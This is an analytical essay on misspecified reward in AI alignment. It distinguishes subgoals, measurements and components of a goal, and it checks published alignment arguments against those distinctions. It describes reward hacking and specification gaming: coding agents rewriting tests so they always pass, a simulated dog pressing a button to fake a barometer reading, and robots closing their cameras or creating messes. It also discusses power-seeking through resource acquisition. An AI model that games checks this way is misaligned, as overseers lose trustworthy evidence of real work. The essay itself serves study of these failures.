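# Telling subgoals from proxy measures in arguments about misspecified reward

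## Goals, subgoals, measurements and rewards

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers and users intend. Much of it concerns systems that learn from reward. A program tries things, a scoring rule assigns numbers to the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The scoring rule rarely matches what its designers want, and a large literature describes the consequences.

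The literature on misspecified reward tends to use "proxy" for whatever the scoring rule rewards in place of the final goal, which is the thing someone wants for its own sake. Some proxies are subgoals, states that help bring the final goal about. Others are measurements, quantities that people read as a sign of how far they have achieved it. Others are components, which are parts of what people want.

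### Reward and value

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, the learner is called an agent. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a textbook chapter by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, gives the standard picture. At each step the agent receives a description of the current state of its surroundings and picks an action. One step later it receives a number, the reward, and enters a new state. The agent's task is to collect the largest total reward over time, so a small reward now can be worth giving up for a larger one later. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state.

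One of the chapter's examples is a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. It gets a reward of 1 for each can, −3 if its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it, and 0 for going home to recharge. Recharging is still useful because a charged robot can search for cans without risking a flat battery. Reward differs from value, which is the total reward an agent can expect from a state onward. A full battery has high value even though the robot gets no reward for having one. Removing all the cans from the office would make a full battery much less valuable without changing the reward function.

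### True reward and proxy reward

The true reward is the function that scores outcomes as the designer wants, and the proxy reward is the function that training uses. Van Roy (2025) points out in *Reward Learning* that the two can be the same in chess, where a reward of 1 for a won position, −1 for a lost one and 0 for everything else leaves nothing out. Nobody can write down such a function for driving well or writing good software, so designers settle for a proxy they can compute.

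Experimenters sometimes build both a proxy reward and a true reward to observe how they differ. In one set-up from *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), a language model answers multiple-choice questions, some of which come with a hint. On the questions with a hint, the model gets proxy reward for choosing the hinted answer and true reward for choosing the correct one, so when the hint is wrong, it can still get full proxy reward for a wrong answer.

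Reward hacking is scoring well on the proxy reward while doing badly on the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gave the first formal definition. *Countdown-Code* (2026) gives a simple version, in which a model has to solve an arithmetic puzzle and a test file checks the answer. The proxy reward is 1 if the test file returns "True", and the true reward is 1 only if the model has solved the puzzle. An attempt counts as hacking if its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0. A model can do this by changing the numbers in the puzzle or by rewriting the test so that it always returns "True".

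Specification gaming is a broader term for meeting the letter of a task description without achieving what its author intended. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the agent flipped the block over instead of stacking it. A student who copies a classmate's homework is also gaming a specification. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) applies the term to an agent that follows a user's prompt to the letter but violates requirements the user never thought to state.

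Under Goodhart's law, the statistical relation between a proxy and a goal tends to break down when someone optimises the proxy. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, studied a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help to regulate a larger number of human drivers. The true reward was short total commuting time, and the proxy was average speed. Under ordinary human driving, higher average speed is correlated with shorter commuting time. When the researchers trained the self-driving cars to maximise average speed, the correlation broke down and commuting times became longer than they had been under ordinary driving.

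### Means and ends

The distinction between a subgoal and a final goal is much older than machine learning, and people make it easily in daily life. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* describes someone who wants chocolate and has to drive to the supermarket to get it, so they put their car keys in their pocket. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, they take the keys out again, because they only wanted them in order to get the chocolate. Yudkowsky argues that people confuse the two kinds of goal when they talk about goals in the abstract, because English uses the same word "want" for the keys and for the chocolate.

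Yudkowsky's remedy is a small formal model. There is a list of outcomes, and each has a utility. There is a list of actions, and each makes the various outcomes more or less probable. The expected utility of an action A is then a sum over outcomes O:

EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A)

Suppose a woman has pneumonia, and her survival has utility 1 and her death 0. She lives with probability 0.9 if she is given penicillin and 0.3 if she isn't, so giving penicillin has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it 0.3. Utility is assigned to outcomes, such as her survival, and expected utility to actions, such as giving penicillin. Both are real numbers, as temperatures and wind speeds are, but Yudkowsky treats substituting one for the other as a type error, the kind of mistake that stops a program from running.

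In this model, penicillin's score comes entirely from the utility of survival and a belief about what the drug does. Someone who thought that penicillin caused pneumonia would rank the two actions in the opposite order, even with the same desire to survive.

Strictly speaking, the model has no subgoals, since actions lead straight to outcomes. Subgoals appear when one adds the events in between. If some state B tends to lead to C however one reaches B, a planner who wants C can save effort by aiming for B first. This shortcut works only where that tendency holds. Being inside the car is usually a good step towards getting to the supermarket, but not for someone who got in by ripping the door off with a steam shovel.

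According to *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, adding up the worth of several subgoals along a causal chain may count the same good more than once. The worth of a final goal can be judged at the event itself, whatever happens later, but the worth of a subgoal lies in what follows from it. Suppose that eating the chocolate is worth 10, that nothing else in the trip is worth anything, and that every step reliably leads to the next. Having the keys, sitting in the car and arriving at the shop are then each worth 10, because chocolate will follow. Adding these to the 10 for the chocolate itself gives a total of 40, although the whole trip is worth only 10.

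In reinforcement learning terms, utility corresponds roughly to true reward and expected utility to value. An agent's score is a sum of rewards, and that sum makes sense only if each reward stands for something good in itself. A designer who also rewards the agent for reaching promising states is treating value as reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, call this conflating reward and value, and show how easily it can happen when a system learns its reward function by watching people. Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may dislike it and eat them for her health. The choice looks the same either way, but in the first case a helpful assistant should cook more vegetables, and in the second it might do better to look for a healthier ice cream.

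### A coding agent and a bug

One example illustrates all three kinds of proxy. The maintainer of an open-source library gets a bug report and passes it to a coding agent, a language model that can search a code base, edit files and run programs. The maintainer wants the bug gone, the rest of the library intact, and code that other people can read. A designer who had to reward this agent could base the reward on several things.

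The agent might begin by writing a short test that triggers the reported failure. Reproducing the bug in this way is a subgoal, because it helps to locate the fault but doesn't fix it. Cheng, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Bug Reproduction for Effective Automated Program Repair at Google*, found that a repair system produced plausible fixes for 30% more bugs when given such tests. ("Plausible" in this field usually means that the fix passes the relevant tests, so this evidence also relies on a measurement.) Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *ReProAgent*, found a smaller gain, with their reproduction tests raising the number of issues that one coding agent resolved from 143 to 153.

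The designer could instead reward the agent when the project's test suite passes. The test result is a measurement, since running the tests doesn't repair anything. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real bug reports, scores fixes this way. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure, which uses two sets of tests that the agent doesn't see. Tests in the first set fail on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Tests in the second set already pass and should keep passing, which guards against a fix that breaks something else.

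The reading can be wrong in both directions. OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. One set of tests imported a function by a name that the description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. According to a further OpenAI audit, one reason for such strictness is that programmers write these tests to check one particular change rather than every possible solution.

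The evaluation group METR (2026) found the opposite kind of error when it asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written patches. About half of the patches that passed the tests were not good enough to merge, even after METR allowed for the maintainers' inconsistency (they accepted only 68% of human patches that their projects had merged). The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and had a single attempt each, so the figure is better evidence about tests than about what coding agents can do.

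Some of those rejected patches worked, but the maintainers turned them down for code quality because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Readable code is part of what the maintainer asked for, but it doesn't remove the bug and is at best a weak sign that the bug is gone. Newer benchmarks try to score readability directly. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* lists style and adherence to a code base's standards alongside correctness, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes the resulting question as whether a patch is good enough to merge. A reward for readability alone would still be a poor one, since a tidy patch could earn it without fixing the bug.

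Whether readability is a goal or a subgoal depends on whose goals are in question. For a maintainer who cares about it only because it makes the next bug easier to fix, readability is a subgoal, as vegetables may be for Alice. In this example, the maintainer wants readable code for its own sake.

### Why the kinds are easy to confuse

Subgoals and measurements are hard to tell apart partly because one object can be involved in both. When an agent repairs a bug, a test that reproduces the bug helps it find a fix and then helps show whether the fix works. In an example from Anthropic, its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes one script for both purposes, and Cheng, Tufano and colleagues (2026) note in *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* that repair systems commonly use these tests in both ways. Having the test is a subgoal, while its change from failing to passing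 is a measurement. We therefore can't classify "the test" as one or the other until we specify which fact about it we mean to reward.

The usual definitions don't help either. Laidlaw and colleagues count a reward function as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that some ordinary policy visits, such as typical human driving. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition. The definition suits its purpose, which is to identify when optimising a proxy makes things worse than ordinary behaviour, but it includes all three kinds. In the logs of a few thousand bug fixes, the successful ones will probably show more reproduced bugs, more passing tests and more readable code than the failures. Each of these is an imperfect stand-in for what the maintainer wants, and each correlates with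 success. The correlation doesn't show whether the quantity helps to cause success, registers it, or is part of it.

That omission matters when someone applies a result about one kind of proxy to another, though it is harmless for many purposes. Suppose a coding agent that earns reward for passing tests learns to rewrite the tests. One writer concludes that designers should never reward intermediate steps. Another concludes that AI systems will come to pursue useful subgoals, such as gaining resources, for their own sake. Both writers draw conclusions about subgoals from a fact about a measurement. Which conclusions about misspecified reward hold for any proxy, and which depend on the kind of proxy?

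## How to tell a subgoal from a measurement

Five questions are usually enough to classify a quantity that someone rewards, or proposes to reward, in place of a goal:

1. Whose goal is it, the designer's or the system's?
2. How do the available actions, the quantity and the goal affect one another?
3. If someone set the quantity directly, would the goal move?
4. Would anyone still want the quantity if it stopped helping?
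5. Is the quantity a step in a plan, or does someone pay for it?

It's best to ask them in this order, because a question about what moves the goal has no answer until it is clear whose goal is meant and what anyone can do about it. Questions 3 and 4 do most of the sorting. In the example of the maintainer and the coding agent, the answers come out like this:

| Quantity | Would setting it directly move the goal? | Would the maintainer want it if it stopped helping? |
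|---|---|---|
| Reproducing the bug (subgoal) | Yes, it makes a fix more likely | No |
| Passing the tests (measurement) | No | No |
| Readable code (component) | Yes, because it is part of the goal | Yes |

### Whose goal

Suppose the coding agent rewrites a failing test so that it passes. The maintainer wants working code, so to the maintainer the agent has tampered with a measurement. If the agent is trying to collect reward, rewriting the test is an effective subgoal for it. Both descriptions are correct, but an argument goes wrong when the writer switches from one to the other partway through and appears to have shown that measurements are subgoals.

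*Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2020) draws a similar distinction between two failures. In the usual one, a programmer picks a poor metric and the system successfully maximises it. Ashton was more interested in the other, where the system has the right reward but fails to earn it because it pursues something that merely predicts that reward. A better metric would fix only the first failure.

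The designer's goal is normally easier to state than the trained system's, which can be unclear. It is also debatable whether a trained system's goals divide neatly into means and ends.

### The causal graph

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. A proxy can have four positions relative to the goal. A parent is a cause of the goal, as reproducing a bug helps a programmer fix it. A child is an effect of the goal, as fixing a bug makes the tests pass. A sibling shares a cause with the goal. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* gives the example of unit tests, which check individual pieces of code. Careful development produces both correct code and plenty of unit tests, so the two go together in human projects, but a language model told to add unit tests can write passing ones without that care. A disconnected proxy has no causal link to the goal, though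 the two may still increase together, as when stickers accumulate on a maintainer's laptop while the code improves.

Only a parent can be a subgoal. Proxies in the other positions can at best serve as measurements, and a child is normally the most dependable of them. Mateusz, writing on the forum LessWrong, sets out the arrangement that a measurement needs:

intervention → target → measure

Here the measure can rise only if the target does, apart from random error. This no longer holds if an extra arrow runs straight from the intervention to the measure, because the measure can then rise without the target. There is such an arrow when a coding agent can edit the test files. Keeping the files out of the agent's reach removes that arrow, though there may be others.

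Components are harder to fit into the diagram because they are neither causes nor effects of the goal. The simplest solution is to draw the goal as a group of nodes that includes readable code.

Drawing the graph correctly is hard. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* points out that people get causes wrong even in public policy, where the systems are relatively simple, and that the damage may become obvious only after a long delay. A partial graph will settle many arguments, but it has to show whether any arrow leads from the quantity to the goal, and whether the available actions can affect the quantity by a path that bypasses the goal.

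### Setting a quantity and selecting for it

Reward models, which learn from human judgements to score a language model's answers, can go wrong because a correlation doesn't show what causes what. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, list "causal misidentification" among the persistent difficulties of training them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) suggests how this might happen with length. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, a reward model may learn to score answers by their length.

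Some invented numbers make the consequences easier to see. Let X be how informative an answer is, and let it follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Quality Q and length L each equal X plus some noise of their own, and each noise term is independent with mean 0 and variance 1:

Q = X + noise₁

L = X + noise₂

Q and L then have variance 2 each. Their covariance is 1, since X is all they share, and so their correlation is 1/√(2 × 2) = 0.5. The best estimate of an answer's quality, given that its length is l, is

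E[Q | L = l] = (Cov(Q, L) / Var(L)) × l = l/2

An answer observed to be 2 units longer than another is therefore 1 unit better on average. But if a writer pads an existing answer by 2 units, L increases while X and noise₁ stay the same, so the quality doesn't change. Making the answer 2 units more informative would increase both its length and its quality by 2.

Padding is an intervention, meaning that someone sets a quantity directly. Statisticians mark this with the word "do". In this example, E[Q | do(L = l)] is 0 for every length l, because setting the length doesn't change the average quality. The third question on the list is about this expression, and the correlation of 0.5 doesn't determine its value.

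Someone can also select on length, which lies between observing it and setting it. For example, they can ask for four answers and keep the longest, without padding any of them. The longest of four is on average about 1.46 units longer than a typical answer and, because length correlates with quality, about 0.73 units better. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, put the difference between selection and intervention at the centre of their scheme. Selecting on a proxy can disappoint because the proxy is noisy, or because extreme cases differ from ordinary ones. Intervening on the proxy can also fail in another way, depending on the direction of the causal arrows.

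*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* blurs this point when it says that "selecting" on length produces longer answers of no better quality. That is true of a model that has learned to pad, but not of choosing among finished answers, where quality rises with length, though only half as fast. If the finished answers are all equally informative, the longest is no better than the rest.

Reinforcement learning probably involves some of each. Early in training, the model gives more of the kinds of long answer it already gave, which resembles picking the longest answer from a pile. But training reinforces whatever made those answers long, and padding is likely to be easier to learn than being informative.

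### A barometer with a button

Ashton built a small simulation in which a learner has to choose between selecting and intervening. A dog wants to go for a walk in Scotland and must decide whether to wear its coat. High air pressure leads to sunshine in the next period with probability 0.9, and low pressure leads to rain with the same probability. The dog can't see the pressure, but it can see a barometer that is right 90% of the time. It can also press a button that sets the barometer to "high".

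The dog gets 8 points for going out in the sun without a coat and 4 for going out in the rain with one. It loses 8 points for wearing a coat in the sun or going without one in the rain, and 1 point for each period it stays at home. In the main experiment, the pressure was equally likely to be high or low in each period, whatever it had been before. Under Ashton's probabilities, sunshine is 82% likely (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) after a high reading that the dog has waited for, but 50% likely after a high reading that it produced by pressing the button.

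Ashton trained two standard learning algorithms, A2C and DQN, on this problem ten times each. In every run, A2C learned to wait for a high reading and then go out without a coat, while DQN learned to press the button whenever the reading was low and then go out without a coat. DQN's average score was 2.05, and A2C's was 4.15. When Ashton let the dog see the pressure itself, DQN found the best strategy every time.

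Ashton tentatively suggests that DQN associates the high readings the dog produced with the good results of genuine ones, because it learns from a store of past experience that mixes the two. The set-up also makes this mistake easy, since the dog can't observe whether it has just pressed the button. This toy experiment from 2020 shows that two learners with the same reward and the same barometer can treat the reading differently, with one using it as information and the other trying to change it. It doesn't show how often larger systems go wrong in this way.

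### Three ways to break the link

Manheim and Garrabrant describe three ways in which an intervention can cut the connection between a metric and a goal.

In a shared-cause intervention, someone acts on a common cause of the metric and the goal. Suppose a developer makes every answer as informative as possible. Length and quality both go up, but the remaining differences in length are noise, so length no longer helps identify the better answers. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a teacher trains students in general test-taking skills, and scores on two tests may then become less correlated. The intervention need not make the outcome worse, but continuing to use the metric to guide decisions may.

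An intermediary intervention occurs partway along the chain from the goal to the metric. In the arithmetic puzzles described earlier, a model that rewrites the test file intervenes in the middle of the chain from a correct solution to the reward.

Metric manipulation means setting the metric itself, as when a teacher changes the grades. Ashton puts the barometer button in this category, and padding an answer belongs there too.

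None of these three diagrams has an arrow from the metric to the goal. They all describe measurements, so a writer who cites them against rewarding a subgoal needs a further argument. Manheim and Garrabrant do mention height as a metric that helps cause the goal, wind speed. They attribute the errors in that case to noise or extreme values, and treat it separately from the causal effects. Someone who builds higher to get more wind will get it up to a certain layer of the atmosphere, above which the relationship between height and wind speed changes.

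Building many windmills in one area slows the wind that made the area attractive. Manheim and Garrabrant say that this kind of failure requires no mistake about the original relationships, since the regulator's own action changes them. Mateusz holds that every Goodhart problem comes from misunderstanding causes, and that a causal graph that seems to break when someone acts on it had left something out. Much of this disagreement is about what belongs in the graph. A graph of wind speeds can be accurate when someone draws it and still be wrong for planning a wind farm, because it has no arrow from windmills back to wind.

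Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi later extended this scheme in *On the strength of goodhart's law*. They distinguish the familiar common cause from a structure they call "mirror confounding" and from a cascading structure they adapt from earlier work. Each structure contains a true goal, a proxy and the variables a model learns from, and some also contain hidden variables. They conclude that a model trained without accounting for the causal structure can end up with a proxy misaligned with the goal.

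### Extra heartbeats after a heart attack

In one medical case, doctors treated a warning sign and many patients died. Some people who survive a heart attack later have extra heartbeats that begin in the lower chambers of the heart. The *Preliminary report* (1989) of a large American trial described these beats as a risk factor for sudden death and noted that nobody knew whether treating them with drugs would reduce the risk.

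Doctors had a correlation and a plausible mechanism to suggest that it would. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* recounts that an extra beat makes the left ventricle contract before it has filled, and that such beats can degenerate into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping. Doctors also had drugs that reduced the number of extra beats.

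The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, the patients had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. After checking that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, the investigators randomly assigned the patient to a drug or a placebo. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final figures for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, caused two-thirds of the deaths.

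The investigators stopped this part of the trial early and continued with a third drug. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that they had to stop that trial too, in 1992, because more of the treated patients were dying.

*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (American College of Cardiology, 2010) concludes that suppressing mild extra beats after a heart attack doesn't improve survival and can increase mortality. The trial tested drugs rather than the effect of fewer extra beats alone, because nobody can change the number of beats without also affecting the heart in other ways. The drugs may have triggered fatal rhythms by a separate route, outweighing some small benefit from having fewer extra beats. The trial therefore shows that doctors could reduce the extra beats and make the outcome much worse, which they couldn't have predicted from the correlation between extra beats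 and death, but it doesn't prove that the beats were only a sign of risk.

The third question should therefore always name the means. "Would fewer extra beats save lives?" may have no usable answer, while "Would suppressing extra beats with flecainide save these patients?" has one. The answer also depends on which patients are treated. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have applied the result too broadly, to heart conditions that the trial never studied.

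### Means, parts and payments

If setting a quantity would affect the goal, the quantity may be a means to the goal or a part of it. The test is whether someone would still want it if it no longer led to anything else. A shopper who hears that the chocolate is gone no longer needs the car keys, which were only a means of getting it. A maintainer who wants readable code for its own sake will still want it in a library that nobody will ever edit again.

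Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* distinguishes subset proxies from correlated proxies. A subset proxy covers some of the features that matter and omits others. A correlated proxy tracks a feature that nobody cares about, because that feature goes along with one that people do care about. A subgoal is a subset proxy, and a measurement is typically a correlated one.

Maximising one component of a goal can leave someone worse off overall, even when they get more of that component. In Neth's example, someone cares equally about happiness and beauty and has limited resources to spend on them. They begin with 3 units of each, for a total of 6. Since beauty is hard to measure, they maximise happiness, and they end up with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. A writer who diagnosed this as a faulty measurement would look for a better happiness test, which wouldn't help because the gain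 in happiness was real.

The last question is about what the quantity does in the system, and one quantity can be a step in one system and a paid item in another. A coding agent that reproduces a bug because it expects this to help will skip the step when the cause is obvious. If the designer pays for each reproduction, the agent has a reason to produce one anyway, and perhaps to produce several. Marklund and colleagues construct an example in which a tiny payment for reaching a useful intermediate state is enough to make the highest-scoring policy stay there for good. (Paying for a step is safer where every route to the goal has to pass through it.)

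A maintainer can look at test results every morning without rewarding anyone for them. The results may still mislead, because tests are imperfect, but the agent gains nothing by making them misleading. So an argument that a measure is a bad reward doesn't show that it isn't useful to look at.

### Quantities with more than one role

Money is both a means to success and a sign of it. A company that wants to make useful products needs money to pay its engineers, and it also treats sales as evidence that customers find the products useful. Looking at how the company gets the money helps separate these roles. A grant pays for engineers but is little evidence that the products are any good. Sales to satisfied customers pay for engineers and also provide that evidence. If the company books a sale to its own subsidiary, reported revenue rises, but the company has no more money to spend and no new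 evidence that its products are useful. Drawing cash and reported revenue as separate nodes is clearer than arguing over what "money" is.

Unit tests are another mixed case. They are a symptom of careful work, as *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* says, but programmers also find bugs by writing them. How much a new test contributes to correct code depends on whether the person or model who wrote it was trying to find something out.

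A quantity's role can also change when the available actions change. Suppose the maintainer wants repairs to reach users quickly and sets up the project to automatically release any patch that passes the tests. Passing used to be only a sign that a patch was ready. Now it also causes the release, so it is both a measurement and a subgoal of getting repairs to users.

Even when the role stays the same, new actions can make a proxy worse. *Constructing Goodhart* gives the example of a nail factory where the value of the output depends on the number of nails, their size and their strength. If the manager decides only how many machines to run, the number of nails is a good target, because machines affect value only through that number. But a manager who can also choose the size of the nails could hit the target by making nails too small to use.

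The amount of optimisation pressure matters too. *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem* compares optimising a proxy to the governor on a steam engine, which keeps adjusting the supply of steam to match demand. On this view, we should check whether improvements in the proxy still produce matching improvements in the goal, since they can stop doing so partway through training. For example, more money makes most poor people happier, but at some level of income the next raise is worth less than the free time given up to earn it. An experiment at low incomes would correctly classify money as a means to happiness, because the causal link is real, but it would not show when to stop pursuing more money.

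## Where alignment writing runs the two together

A simple way to check an argument about proxies is to replace the word "proxy" with the name of the quantity and whether it is a subgoal or a measure, then see whether each step still follows. Some well-known passages pass this check and are only loosely worded, but others need an unstated premise to reach their conclusion.

### One robot, two rewards

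*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* repeats an example it credits to Amodei and colleagues, in which a cleaning robot rewarded for not seeing any messes might "simply close its cameras ...".

Seeing no messes is a proxy measure of how clean a room is. A robot rewarded for seeing no messes has a reason to close its cameras, but it has no reason to make new messes. Each one would lower its reward until the robot cleaned it up, and cleaning it up would only bring the reward back to its earlier level. The robot gains by making messes only if it is rewarded for each mess it cleans up, which is a subgoal because it helps make the room clean.

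The sentence therefore describes two robots with different rewards. This hardly matters in an illustration, because both failures are possible. But someone who took them for one failure might install a camera that the robot can't close and expect it to stop both. The new camera would show the messes that the first robot avoided seeing, but it would also correctly show that the second had cleaned up everything it spilled. An accurate version of the sentence would be, "A robot that gets reward for not seeing messes might close its cameras, and a robot that gets reward for each mess it cleans might make more of them."

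### Resources as a "spurious" correlate

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, ask which goals a trained system is likely to learn. Their rule of thumb is that the more consistently a goal correlates with reward, the more likely the system is to learn it. One of their three reasons to expect bad goals is "spurious correlations" between rewards and features of the environment.

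In one example, an agent in a toy environment got reward for opening boxes, each of which needed a key. Boxes outnumbered keys during training. When keys outnumbered boxes in the test, the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for. The second example is a conjecture that training might consistently reinforce the goal of acquiring resources, because many real tasks require them.

Keys and resources are both subgoals. Keys go together with reward because they help to cause it, so "spurious" is an odd word for the link, at least as statisticians use it. (In machine learning, people also use it for any correlation that may fail outside the training data, which is probably what Ngo and colleagues mean.)

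The label matters because it suggests a remedy. Ngo and colleagues expect training on a wider range of tasks to remove many spurious correlations. That should work for something like background colour, which is unlikely to accompany reward in every task. It won't work for resources if the new tasks also require them, because each such task makes the link between resources and reward more consistent. To separate the two, a designer would have to include tasks where extra resources are useless, just as some training levels could have had more keys than boxes.

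Ngo and colleagues don't make this mistake. They give resources as an example of a correlation that might persist through broader training, and later call acquiring resources a subgoal that would help with many final goals. Their conclusion holds, and only the label needs to change: "Because many tasks require resources, training on more of them could reinforce acquiring resources, unless some of the tasks make extra resources useless."

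### What evolution selected for

Writers on alignment often compare training to evolution, which selected humans for spreading their genes and produced people who want other things. Ngo and colleagues describe these as goals "correlated with genetic fitness" and give social approval as an example. *Scheming AIs* (2023) asks readers to guess what sorts of people would come to dominate if human technology stayed at its current level while evolution continued for vastly longer. One candidate is people who value something "very closely correlated" with fitness, such as having as many children as possible. dynomight, in *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, prefers the word "subgoal" and lists food, safety, friends, status and finding a mate.

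Everything on dynomight's list is a subgoal, as is social approval, because it helps people survive and have children. Having children is closer to a component, since it is a large part of what biologists mean by fitness (the rest is mostly helping relatives have children). Sweetness is an example of a measurement, since our ancestors could tell from it that a fruit contained sugar.

Sweetness, sex and having children all correlate with fitness, but modern technology affects them differently. Diet drinks are sweet without containing sugar, and contraception lets people have sex without having children. Someone who wants as many children as possible can still have them. The answer to the thought experiment in *Scheming AIs* therefore depends on which correlate the reader has in mind. People who want many children would probably do well under further selection, while people who only want sex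 might not. The example in the text is the kind that holds up best, so it would be a mistake to apply the answer to food or sex.

A more serious error is to cite evolution as evidence about bad measurements. In natural selection, genes that leave more copies become more common without anything measuring how many children someone has. Better measurement therefore would not have prevented hunger from evolving. Marklund and colleagues mention a more fitting explanation from work on evolved reward functions, which often include instrumental goals because this speeds up learning. That may be why the desires for food and play seem hardwired.

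The analogy to evolution holds if it says that selection for reproduction produced people who want food, approval and sex, which helped to cause reproduction, and that people still want these things where they no longer have that effect. This is a claim about subgoals that appeared under an accurate criterion, so it doesn't support the claim that a system will pursue a faulty measurement.

### Goodhart's law and the pursuit of power

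The forum post *All I know is Goodhart* distinguishes a weaker version of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy merely differs from the real objective, from a stronger one, in which maximising the proxy makes the objective worse. In the post's example, a factory owner wants nails and uses the number of straight pieces of metal as a proxy. As a powerful agent takes control of more of the world's metal, there are more straight pieces but fewer real nails.

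In the comments, readers disagree about why this is dangerous. One says the worst part is that people can know the real objective only by measuring it. Another says that the agent has one goal and we have others, so it gains power by taking it from us: "That's why instrumental convergence is so bad." (Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would share subgoals such as gaining resources.) A third replies with an example that involves no adversary. Someone's utility is

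U = x + 2y

but y has always been 10, so they have never noticed that it matters, and they maximise x. They start at x = 2, with a utility of 22. Raising x to 10 brings utility to 30. But x and y draw on the same pool, so that x + y can't exceed 20. From then on each extra unit of x costs a unit of y, and at x = 20 and y = 0 utility is down to 20.

The commenters discuss three kinds of quantity. The count of metal pieces is a poor measure of nail production. In the numerical example, x is a component. Power is a subgoal of the agent, not of the people who built it.

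Calling all of this "Goodhart's law" makes it easy to infer, mistakenly, that an agent will seize power because it is maximising a proxy. Goodhart's law is about how a proxy relates to a goal, and it has no premise about power. The argument about power applies even when no proxy is involved. An agent that wanted to count grains of sand would have the same reason to take our resources, though nobody ever took that count as a stand-in for human welfare. Manheim, who also commented, advised the others to separate the mechanisms, and the commenter who gave the numerical example later admitted forgetting the full implications of instrumental convergence.

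The repaired argument needs two premises: "An agent that maximises a proxy may have a goal that differs from ours. If it can also get more of what it wants by taking resources we need, it has a reason to take them." The first premise could be true of a program that plays a video game badly without affecting anyone's resources.

### Ranking policies

The best case for using one word is that, for some purposes, the kind of proxy really makes no difference. Skalse and colleagues asked whether improving a policy according to the proxy could ever make it worse according to the true reward. They score a policy π by adding up rewards over all states s and actions a:

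J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

F(s, a) is the number of times the policy is expected to take action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. Two reward functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, so that for some π and π′

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two reward functions are unhackable if they never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. A tie under one of the functions doesn't count as a reversal. Two functions are unhackable for uninteresting reasons if they are equivalent, meaning they rank all policies identically, or if one is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same score.

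In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner cares equally about each. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable as long as the robot simply picks a set of rooms, because it never ranks a set above one that the owner likes more. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse.

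The safe version is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose policy A cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and does nothing else, while policy B always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic with probability 0.5. Their proxy scores are 0.6 and 0.5, so the proxy ranks A higher, but their true scores are 0.6 and 1.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the available policies include an open set, meaning roughly that one can adjust a policy slightly in any direction and stay within the set, then two non-trivial reward functions are unhackable only if they are equivalent. The result also holds when only nearly optimal policies are considered, or only nearly deterministic ones, since both sets contain open sets.

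This is because J is linear in the visit counts, so each reward function has a direction in which its score rises fastest. Let u₁ and u₂ be unit vectors in these directions for the two reward functions, with an angle θ between them. Unless θ is 0, a small step along u₁ − u₂ raises the first score and lowers the second, each in proportion to 1 − cos θ.

With a finite list of policies, there may be no such small step. Skalse and colleagues proved that for such a list there is an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added a condition that the original proof had used without stating, which is that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. If they do, a second reward function can only keep the policies' order, reverse it or make them all tie.

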